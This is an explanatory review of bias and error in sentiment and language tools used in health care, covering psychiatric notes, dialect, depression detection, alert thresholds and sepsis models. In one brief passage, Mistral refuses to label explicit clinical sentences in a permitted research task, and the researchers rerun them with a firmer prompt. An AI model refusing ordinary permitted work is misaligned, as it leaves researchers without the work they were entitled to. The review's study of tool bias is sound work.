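In the United States, doctors diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and many researchers suspect that misdiagnosis is part of the reason. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* looks for a link between this disparity and the wording of clinical notes. The study used the first emergency psychiatric note of each of 29,005 patients at a large medical centre. Of these patients, 8,114 were diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the others with anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. Based on the published counts, 36 percent of the Black patients and 21 percent of the White patients were in the schizophrenia group.

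Mistral-7B, a small LLM, labelled each sentence as a patient reading it might feel about it. The measure of bias was

negative sentence ratio = negative sentences / all sentences

The ratio averaged 0.28 for patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis and 0.22 for other patients. After adjustment for age, sex, race, income and history, it was the strongest predictor of the diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 1.34 (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.52). On its own, a higher ratio was associated with higher odds of schizophrenia (1.80) and depression (1.41) and lower odds of anxiety (0.73) and trauma-related disorders (0.51). These odds ratios are hard to interpret because the paper describes logistic regression but reports statistics that normally come from linear regression.

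Black patients' notes averaged 6.6 negative sentences, fewer than Asian patients' notes (7.1), but they were the shortest, at 27 sentences, so their ratio of negative sentences to all sentences was 0.24. That is barely above the overall average, and race explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the ratio. The reason the notes were shorter is unknown, and the researchers suggest studying whether short notes go with poorer care.

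The paper's main claim is that the ratio accounts for part of the racial gap in diagnosis. Being Black raised the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis in the model without the ratio (odds ratio 1.10) but had no significant effect in the model with it. However, the larger model also lets the effect of the ratio vary by race, so its coefficient for race, as the formula is written, describes only patients whose notes have no negative sentences. In that model, a high ratio raised the odds more for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients, so the gap seems to widen as notes become more negative.

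The ratio may also reflect how ill the patients were. People with severe psychosis do and say things that sound bad in a note, and psychiatrists often write the note with a diagnosis already in mind. The researchers think severity is a less likely explanation because Mistral refused to label some of the most explicit sentences, but they reran those sentences with a firmer prompt. Mistral also made labeling errors. In a check of 90 sentences, 78 percent of those it labeled negative were actually negative, and it identified 70 percent of all the negative sentences.

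Harsh wording can affect later decisions, whatever its cause. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine leading LLMs on clinical vignettes written with and without stigmatizing language. All nine recommended less intensive treatment when the language was stigmatizing, though the size of the effect varied between models and cases. Software can pass on a clinician's prejudice in this way even without data on the patient's race.

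### Changing one word and comparing the scores

To isolate bias in a tool, researchers hold the text still. A substitution test takes a sentence, changes only a name, a group word or a disability term, and compares the scores. Any difference beyond the tool's random variation must come from the change. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, ran TextBlob on a one-line description of a neighbour and changed only the adjective:

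| Adjective | TextBlob's score for the sentence |
|---|---|
| tall | 0.00 |
| beautiful | 0.85 |
| mentally handicapped | −0.10 |
| blind | −0.50 |

TextBlob averages word values, so if a blind patient writes "I am blind, and a nurse described the beautiful garden to me", the comment scores about 0.18, the average of −0.50 for "blind" and 0.85 for "beautiful". Without the first three words, it would score 0.85. An eye ward could therefore score lower than other wards only because its patients mention why they are there.

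Venkit and colleagues built 1,920 test sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a ... friend", and filled them with four kinds of term. Clinical terms included "hearing loss" and "depression", and everyday terms included "deaf", "blind" and "autistic". For comparison, they used words for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and common adjectives such as "new" and "good". They calculated

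average change = mean of (score with the term − score without it)

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Words for non-disabled people | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google's language service | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The paper concludes that all the tools are biased against disabled people. The evidence is strong for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, but weak for Google's service, because common adjectives lowered its scores as much as disability terms did. VADER's scores dropped sharply for clinical terms, probably because of words such as "loss" and "depression", which are negative in everyday English but may just name the reason for a hospital visit.

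### What has changed in recent models

Fixed templates are short and artificial, so *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses an LLM to write more varied sentences about a group, then a second version of each with only the group word changed. This makes it easier to test a sentiment tool on many groups, but a person still needs to check that the swap hasn't changed the meaning in other ways.

*AccessEval* (2025) compared LLMs' answers to pairs of questions, only one of which mentioned a disability. VADER gave the answer to the disability question the lower score in 59 percent of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51 percent for GPT-4o. About half would be lower by chance if disability made no difference and there were no ties, so the GPT-4o figure is weak evidence of a difference. VADER is also poorly suited to this comparison because it scores terms such as "hearing loss" as negative whatever the tone, and an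 answer about hearing loss will probably repeat the term. When an LLM scored the answers instead, the answer to the disability question scored lower in 29 percent of pairs for Claude and 49 percent for GPT-4o. These tests cover the tone of what LLMs write, not the labels they give to patients' text.

A recent substitution test gave more reassuring results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain that were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied through a name. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in rated pain was smaller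 than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

The choice of model mattered much more. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending a high opioid dose ranged from 6 percent for one model to 93 percent for another. The evidence is also less precise for opioids than for pain ratings. In the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

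Two details of Young and Matthews's method would improve any substitution test of a sentiment tool. They used two names for each group, and one model, Gemma 3, rated the pain of "Greg Baker" lower than that of anyone else. If he had been the only White man in the test, the model would have seemed to rate every other group's pain higher. They also asked each question several times, because an LLM's answers vary randomly. They cite an audit in which swapping a patient's gender changed 10 to 44 percent of triage decisions, and another in which repeating a prompt changed up to 24 percent of actions. The effect of a swap is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the same model's answers change when the same task is repeated.

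These results do not show that the same models are unbiased when they analyze sentiment in real text. Young and Matthews measured pain ratings, not sentiment, and their method gives every patient the same description. Real patients describe themselves in their own dialect, and clinicians may describe them with different degrees of respect.

### Dialect and false anger

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own consistent grammar, which can, for example, omit "is", as in "She a nurse". Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of AAVE. Three African American speakers of AAVE decided which emotions those tweets expressed, and the whole group of 12 readers labelled the rest.

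SpanEmo, a widely used BERT-type model, found anger where human readers saw none in 25 percent of the tweets with few features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 60 percent of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such mistakes overall, but it wrongly found anger 2.8 times as often in the tweets with many AAVE features as in those with few, and it missed joy four times as often. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community texts did only slightly better, with a ratio of 2.6 for anger.

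Swear words explain part of the problem. In AAVE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", as in "I divorced his ass". Software and readers from outside the community both gave wording like this more weight than the community's own readers did. If everyone who labels the comments in a hospital's reference standard comes from outside the patients' community, the labels will contain the same mistake as the software, and the software will look accurate.

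The tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and are not about health, and usually only one or two people labelled each AAVE tweet. Still, a similar error in a patient inbox could have serious effects. Staff might see an "angry" label on a worried patient's message before they read it, or a filter for abusive messages might hold the message back.

### Depression that the usual words don't reveal

Depressed people tend to write "I", "me" and "my" more often, and many detectors rely on this. Rai, Stade and colleagues tested this pattern in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), using the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half White, matched by age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more often. Black participants used it more than White participants overall,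 but those with severe depression used it no more than those without depression. Five groups of negative words, including words about worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression only in White participants.

The researchers then trained models on one group's posts and tested them on each group. The figures are correlations between predicted and reported severity, where 1 is perfect.

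| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, explains only about 15 percent of the variation in severity, and a correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2 percent. Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for Black participants, although the usual remedy for such a gap is to collect more training data from the group the model serves badly.

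Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or that it shows in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may be due to the study's use of public posts. People who face racism have good reason to keep mental illness out of such posts, he argues, and might discuss it in private messages or therapy instead. He also notes that the study used an old language model, and that newer LLMs were trained on far more text.

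A later study, *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025), tested both points, but on too few people to settle them. It compared GPT-4o-mini with an older model trained on mental health text, using transcripts of clinical interviews. GPT-4o-mini was better overall and had a smaller gap between men and women. The racial gaps remained, and neither more examples nor an instruction to treat everyone equally reduced them reliably. Only nine Black and three Hispanic participants had depression, so missing one Hispanic patient lowers that group's detection rate by 33 percentage points.

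### Second-language writers and translated text

There is much less evidence about patients who write in a second language or whose words reach the software through a translation. Developers often leave these patients out. For *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, researchers started with more than a million messages between diabetes patients and their clinicians in northern California, then removed all non-English messages and those written by caregivers for patients. This made the data more uniform, but a tool built on them has no known error rate for patients whose caregivers write for them.

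Someone writing in a second language may know only "bad" for a pain that a native speaker would call "excruciating", or may misspell a word so that it doesn't match the tool's lexicon. They may also leave out the softening phrases that English speakers use in complaints, so a polite request reads as a demand. Translation adds errors too. In Spanish, "me molesta la rodilla" usually means "my knee hurts", but the literal translation, "my knee annoys me", turns a symptom into irritation. These are inferences from how the tools work, not measured effects.

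Running the software in the original language may not solve the problem. Junias and colleagues cite research in which models generally detected depression more accurately in English than in other languages. A hospital could measure the effect of translation by having bilingual staff label a sample of original messages, then comparing the software's results on both the originals and the translations with those labels.

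### Finding biased wording so that people can correct it

Software can also search notes for stigmatizing language so that the writer or a department can change it, but searching for particular words is not enough. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* starts from a list of 55 words that experts considered stigmatizing or flattering. Three clinicians then read 1,015 excerpts that contained such words, taken from notes on births in New York, and judged 54 percent neutral, 27 percent flattering and only 19 percent stigmatizing. Software that flagged every excerpt as stigmatizing would be wrong about four times in five.

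Whether a word is stigmatizing depends on context. "Difficult" is neutral in "a difficult extraction" during a birth, but stigmatizing in "a difficult historian", meaning a patient who gives a confusing account. The researchers trained models on the birth notes and tested them on other birth notes and on 275 excerpts from Boston discharge summaries from many specialties. The scores are F1 averaged over the three labels.

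| Model and method | Birth notes | Boston notes |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, trained, with the key word pointed out | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Small Llama model, trained, with the key word pointed out | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Large Llama model, prompt only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Large Llama model, prompt with the key word pointed out | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Large Llama model, improved prompt with examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Training no longer beat prompting in Boston, where the small trained model did slightly worse than the large one prompted with the key word. The paper reports a 44 percent drop in GatorTron's score, but a fall from 0.96 to 0.66 is 31 percent. A model trained on the Boston notes started lower but dropped much less, from 0.80 on those notes to 0.71 on the birth notes.

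The researchers attribute the drop to differences between specialties. Their choice of excerpts may also have contributed. Thirteen of the 55 words never occurred in the birth notes, but the Boston sample contains five excerpts for every word, so nearly a quarter of the Boston test used words that the model had never seen in training. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a detector built in one department will work in another. The labels also came only from clinicians, and patients may take offence at wording that clinicians consider neutral.

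Bilotta and colleagues would like to give doctors feedback on their own notes. They say researchers still need to test whether this feedback changes how doctors write and whether better wording improves care.

### Why a detector and a predictor pull in opposite directions

A tool that detects biased wording flags a harsh phrase as a fault to correct, but a model that predicts a diagnosis can use the same phrase as evidence about the patient.

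Suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms, but their doctors distrust 30 of them. The doctors describe those 30 harshly and diagnose schizophrenia in 12 of them (40 percent), compared with 14 of the other 70 (20 percent). A model given only the symptoms assigns everyone the same risk, 26 percent, and has an AUROC of 0.50. A model also given the wording assigns the distrusted patients a risk of 40 percent and the others 20 percent. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.61, but it has learned only which patients the doctors distrusted.

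The second model scores better on the usual measures because the recorded diagnosis used as the correct answer contains the same prejudice as the notes. A hospital could use the negative sentence ratio from the emergency psychiatry study to find notes that need a second look. It could also feed the ratio into a diagnostic model, but that would make the next patient with a harsh note more likely to get the same label.

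If the detector led doctors to stop writing harshly about patients they distrust, the predictor would lose its extra information and its AUROC would fall back to 0.50. A hospital that watched only that figure might conclude that its notes had become less useful. It can avoid this mistake by removing the flagged wording from a sample of notes and checking how much each group's predictions change. Where possible, it should also judge the predictor against an outcome that doesn't depend on the writer's opinion, such as a later independent assessment by a clinician who has not read the original note.

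## Turning a score into an action: thresholds, alerts and harm

A wrong score causes harm only when someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. In *From model failure to system harm* (2026), Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide this path into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a wrong output, the response of staff, a changed decision, and harm.

The software labels the "no rush" message about chest pressure on the stairs as neutral, perhaps because its training data contained few understated messages. The inbox places it below the angry messages, and staff who start at the top don't reach it that day. The doctor, who would have sent the patient to hospital that afternoon, reads it the next morning, too late to prevent a heart attack. An assistant who skimmed the whole queue at noon could have prevented the delay.

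Many errors stop before they harm a patient. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful advice from an LLM in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the tool. A tool's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many patients come to harm, even when staff copy some of the errors.

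### Five routes from a wrong label to a wrong decision

Public incident databases contain no clear case of a sentiment tool harming a patient. The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, held 1,597 records on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. In late November, the database's *Patients* page, which lists only incidents tagged as harming patients, included none involving a sentiment tool, a needless crisis call or an unread complaint. A wider search of the database for sentiment analysis found one case, from 2017 and outside health care, in which a Google tool gave negative scores to words such as "gay" and "jew".

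Finding no cases in the database is weak evidence of safety. Its editors collect cases from the news, and critics cited in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) say this limits what people can learn from it about failures in everyday use. Few health cases of any kind reach such databases. Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May (2025), in *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, found 82 health cases in another public collection. Sentiment errors are especially unlikely to make the news, because a patient who waits a day too long for an answer rarely learns that software scored the message.

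| Wrong decision | Evidence of harm | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see a patient later than they should | Allegation about a similar tool | A bed-ranking system in Brazil |
| Someone makes a needless crisis call | Inference only | A sepsis alert that nearly led to dangerous treatment |
| A patient gets a gloomier prognosis | Inference, with some support from tests on invented cases | LLMs that recommended less treatment after reading harsh notes |
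| Nobody reads a complaint | Inference only | None found |
| A false label stays in the record | Reports about similar tools | False entries by AI scribes and summarisers |

The most serious case is an allegation, listed in the AI Incident Database, that a system for ranking patients who needed hospital beds in Minas Gerais, Brazil, delayed a woman's intensive care before she died. Nothing in the entry suggests that the system scored tone. Software that does work from patients' words can also underrate danger. In a test, OpenAI's health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases, according to OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026). This result comes from a study, not from records of injured patients.

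Some needless crisis calls are almost certain, since most flags are false alarms where danger is rare, but harm from those calls is still an inference. The closest case involves an infection alert. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), a nurse in Nevada described a sepsis alert that triggered an urgent protocol, including intravenous fluids, for an older patient on dialysis. The nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a doctor ordered a different treatment. The alert may have been right about the infection, in which case the danger came from the standard response it triggered.

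A more pessimistic prognosis could harm a patient by becoming self-fulfilling. Suppose a model lowers a patient's predicted chance of survival because one doctor wrote pessimistic notes, and the team then limits treatment. If the patient dies, the prediction will look accurate. The evidence for this is indirect, because the LLMs that recommended less treatment after harsh notes were judging invented cases.

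An unread complaint is the hardest error to detect. If managers open only the comments labelled negative, nobody investigates the cheerful comment from a patient who was given tablets meant for the woman in the next bed. The patient has already reported the mistake and has no reason to complain again, so the hospital has no reason to look for it.

False entries in medical records are much better documented, though they come from software that writes text, not software that scores it. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who had agreed to AI transcription of an appointment. She found the claim about mushrooms in a letter from her specialist to her family doctor. The letter gave the supposed drug use as a possible reason for earlier bleeding around her kidneys, according to the ABC News report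 quoted in jmason.ie's *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (2026). Nolan (2025) reported that in London, a false diabetes entry in an AI-generated summary led to a mistaken invitation to diabetic screening. NHS officials called it a one-off human error.

Both patients noticed the error because it was a statement they could read and deny. A label such as "hostile" or "low risk" in a field that patients never see would be harder to challenge, and other software could keep using it for years.

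### Choosing the cutoff

Most tools produce a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before staff act. Suppose a message has probability p of being urgent. If staff move it to the front of the queue, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here an interruption for a routine message. If they leave it where it is, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of missing an urgent one. Acting is worthwhile when

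p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an urgent message is 50 times worse than making a needless call, the cutoff for calling is a 1/51 chance that the message is urgent, or about 2 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 percent. Software that reports the likelier of two labels uses the 50 percent cutoff, so it would label a message "not urgent" even if it had a 30 percent chance of being urgent, 15 times the 2 percent cutoff.

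*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment and points out that the ratio of the two harms is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. A clinic still has to choose a ratio, and accepting the default threshold in effect treats a missed heart attack as no worse than an unnecessary phone call.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, so it doesn't work with VADER's scores. An LLM that answers only "urgent" or "routine" gives the clinic no number to compare with a cutoff. Poor calibration changes the effective cutoff without anyone noticing. If a tool reports half the true probability, a cutoff of 2 percent leaves out every message with a true risk below 4 percent. A 4 percent cutoff would be correct only if a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm, not 50 times.

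### Why the less accurate tool can be better

Suppose two tools screen the same 1,000 messages, of which 50 are urgent.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 96% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Urgent messages caught | 35 | 48 |
| Urgent messages missed | 15 | 2 |
| Routine messages flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 90.3% |
| Net benefit at a 5% cutoff | 0.034 | 0.043 |

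Tool A is more accurate, but it misses 15 urgent messages and Tool B misses two.

Net benefit takes the costs into account. It comes from decision curve analysis, a method that dates from 2006, according to *Decision curve analysis*. The formula, as printed in a liver cancer study, *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, is

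net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of messages and p_t the cutoff. At a cutoff of 5 percent, the last term, p_t/(1 − p_t), is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one urgent message caught. Tool A scores 0.035 − 0.019/19 = 0.034, and Tool B scores 0.048 − 0.095/19 = 0.043. Tool B's higher score is equivalent to catching nine more urgent messages per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. In this example, the cutoff doesn't change which messages each tool flags, only how much a false alarm counts.

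Any tool should also have a higher net benefit than flagging nothing or flagging everything. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, and at this cutoff so does flagging everything (0.05 − 0.95/19 = 0).

The choice of tool depends on how much worse the clinic considers a miss than a false alarm. In the same counts, Tool B catches 13 more urgent messages than Tool A but raises 76 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is at least six times as bad. The choice between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in the epilepsy clinic's test depends on the same ratio. Treating every message as urgent would catch the last two urgent messages that Tool B misses but add 855 false alarms, which makes sense only if a miss is at least about 430 times as bad.

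### Setting an alert budget first

Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, but in practice the hundredth in a week does more harm than the first, because by then staff may have stopped responding. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore want each unit to agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model.

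Martin-Loeches and Cai give the example of an intensive care unit with 20 beds, where software scores every patient six times a day, or 120 scores in total. If 5 percent of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20 percent, about five of the six daily alerts lead to nothing useful. If the unit will accept at most two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be useful, the alert rate can be no higher than 2/120, or 1.7 percent, and the positive predictive value must be at least 33 percent. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are only illustrative. A real alert budget depends on staffing, on whether alerts interrupt people, and on the consequences of a missed deterioration.

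A budget also limits how many patients the tool can help. The share of cases it catches is

sensitivity = (alerts × positive predictive value) / true cases

If five of the 120 daily scores come before a deterioration, two alerts a day would catch 40 percent of these cases if both were correct. If only one alert in three were correct, they would catch an average of 13 percent. A unit that wants to catch most cases must accept more alerts, find a better model or rely on other checks.

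The message example has the same conflict. If the clinic can promptly handle only 60 flagged messages in every 1,000, it can keep up with Tool A, which flags 54, but not with Tool B, which flags 143. The clinic can add staff to use Tool B, or it can choose Tool A and leave 13 additional urgent messages in the ordinary queue. Net benefit does not settle that choice, but it quantifies the benefit lost because of the staff shortage.

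### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

No sentiment tool has had its alerts tested on a large scale in live care, but a model that predicts sepsis has. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18 percent of stays. By these counts, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert matters most.

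Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely when the illness began. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but in only 53 percent when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from traces of what clinicians already suspected, the same leakage that inflates predictions from the tone of notes. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts in 2023.

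Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at all four. The table shows its performance at each site, with the cutoff set to catch 60 percent of cases.

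| Health system | Cutoff (0–100) | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital can't reuse another hospital's cutoff. Catching the same share of cases required a cutoff of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, even though all four sites had tuned the model to their own patients. The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases in Michigan. With them included, the model would have caught about 42 percent of cases.

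The result also depends on how researchers count alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and hid its scores from staff. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse on duty experiences.

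Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden, though they add that it can't make the alerts more accurate. In Boston, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think an early false alarm silences the later alert that would have been correct. A clinic that mutes repeat warnings about an anxious patient's messages would run the same risk.

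Alerts can still help when staff respond to them quickly. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an evaluation of another sepsis system, covering 590,736 patients. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The figure is adjusted for differences between the patients, but staff chose which alerts to confirm, so some of the gap may reflect which patients they chose.

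### When staff believe the label

Human review of the software's output before a decision is a safeguard only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a study of mammograms the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images, each with a suggested category they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

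| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The study used a simulated product that was wrong unusually often, so the effect may be a different size in a hospital.

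Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses were right less often, by 11.3 percentage points, when they used systematically biased AI. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice improved decisions, but wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice. A study of live AI suggestions in simulated primary care consultations also found a sign of over-reliance. Training may reduce automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with breast imaging cases, found much less of it at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09), though it tested only 20 residents.

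None of these experiments used sentiment labels, so it is unknown how strongly an "angry" or "low risk" tag sways a nurse. The tag might have less influence than a diagnostic suggestion, because the nurse can read the message and judge its tone herself. It might have more influence in a busy inbox, where she sees the tag first and only skims the text. A clinic could test this by showing some staff messages with deliberately wrong tags and other staff the same messages without tags.

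### Text that nobody was prompted to read

Reviewers who check only flagged text can remove false alarms, but they can't find cases the tool missed. Suppose staff review every message that Tool A flags and never make a mistake. They will discard all 19 false alarms, which raises the specificity from 98 to 100 percent. The sensitivity stays at 70 percent, because the 15 missed messages are among the 946 that weren't flagged, which staff don't review.

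*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates two errors people make when they rely on software. A commission error is following wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The experiments above mostly measure commission errors. Omission errors are harder to study because the person makes no visible decision.

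How much harm a miss does depends on whether anyone reads the unflagged text. In a clinic inbox, someone eventually reads every message, so a missed one waits longer. In a hospital that collects thousands of comments, or a chatbot company with a billion users, nobody may ever read a missed comment or chat. Having a human review every flag is therefore a much weaker safeguard for comments and chats than for an inbox, even if the software and the reviewers are equally good.

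The only way to find the misses is to read some of the unflagged text, and a small sample is not enough. If staff read 100 of Tool A's 946 unflagged messages, chosen at random, they would expect to find one or two urgent ones, but there is nearly a one in five chance that they would find none. With Tool B, which leaves two urgent messages among 857, the chance of finding none is 78 percent. A sample of 100 with no urgent messages would therefore be equally reassuring for both tools, although Tool A misses more than seven times as many urgent messages as Tool B.

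## Testing a sentiment tool before clinical use

Reading 100 unflagged messages reveals little because urgent messages are rare. An accuracy test must therefore be planned around the number of urgent messages in the sample. Accuracy is only one of the things to check before staff act on a score. The steps below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a tool that fails early does not use up the budget for the later steps.

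| Step | What it shows | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the target | What the score is for | Nobody can say who would act differently because of it |
| 2. Build a reference standard | Whether people agree on the right answer | Trained readers often choose different labels |
| 3. Compare with simple baselines and current practice | What the tool adds | A keyword list or the assistant at the desk does as well |
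| 4. Test hard cases | Which kinds of wording cause errors | "Pain" and "no pain" get the same score |
| 5. Test at another site and by subgroup | Whether the error rates hold elsewhere | Sensitivity drops in one clinic or language group |
| 6. Run a silent evaluation | Whether the tool works on live data, in time | Flags appear after staff have already replied |
| 7. Study the effect on care | Whether patients benefit | Urgent messages wait as long as before |
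| 8. Monitor | Whether the earlier results still hold | The share of flagged messages shifts and nobody knows why |

### Naming the decision

Clinicians don't treat sentiment, so it is a poor target for a clinical tool. A clinic could instead write a rule such as "if the software marks a message urgent, a nurse reads it within an hour". This rule specifies the target (urgency), who acts and how quickly, which helps the clinic decide what to measure. The target may be satisfaction with food or nursing for a comments dashboard, and distress or danger for a crisis line. Software that labels tone with 95 percent accuracy may still perform poorly on any of these targets.

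Martin-Loeches and Cai argue that what a model predicts matters more than the text it uses. The tone of nursing notes adds little to a severity score when predicting death within 30 days. But a sepsis detection model developed on 218,715 hospital episodes, which took 73 percent of its predictors from clinical notes, reached an AUROC of 0.95 with 39.6 percent fewer false positives than the best rule-based system. The comparison is loose because the sepsis model extracted clinical facts from the notes and did not score their tone. It shows that notes contain useful information, but not that a sentiment score would do well if used to predict a different outcome.

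### Labels that people can agree on

Labelling starts with a written question and examples. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, an Australian study of public opinion about Covid-19 measures, reviewers labelled the sentiment toward the health measure rather than the mood of the whole text, a rule that also suits patient feedback. An angry tweet about people who refuse masks would count as positive toward masks. Two reviewers labelled 400 tweets and 400 news items, met after the first 50 to clarify the guidelines, and settled disagreements by discussion.

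The reviewers also removed items that contained too little information to label, but a tool used in a hospital will have to score such texts too. A clinic testing a tool should keep them under a label such as "cannot tell" and report how the tool handles them.

Who should label the test data depends on what the tool is meant to measure. Clinicians can judge medical urgency. Patients are the best judges of their own worry, so a clinic could ask a sample of them to rate it from 0 to 10 when they send a message. If the tool is meant to measure how a note affects its reader, patients should read and rate the notes. These patients should come from the communities the tool will serve, since outsiders can mistake a dialect for anger.

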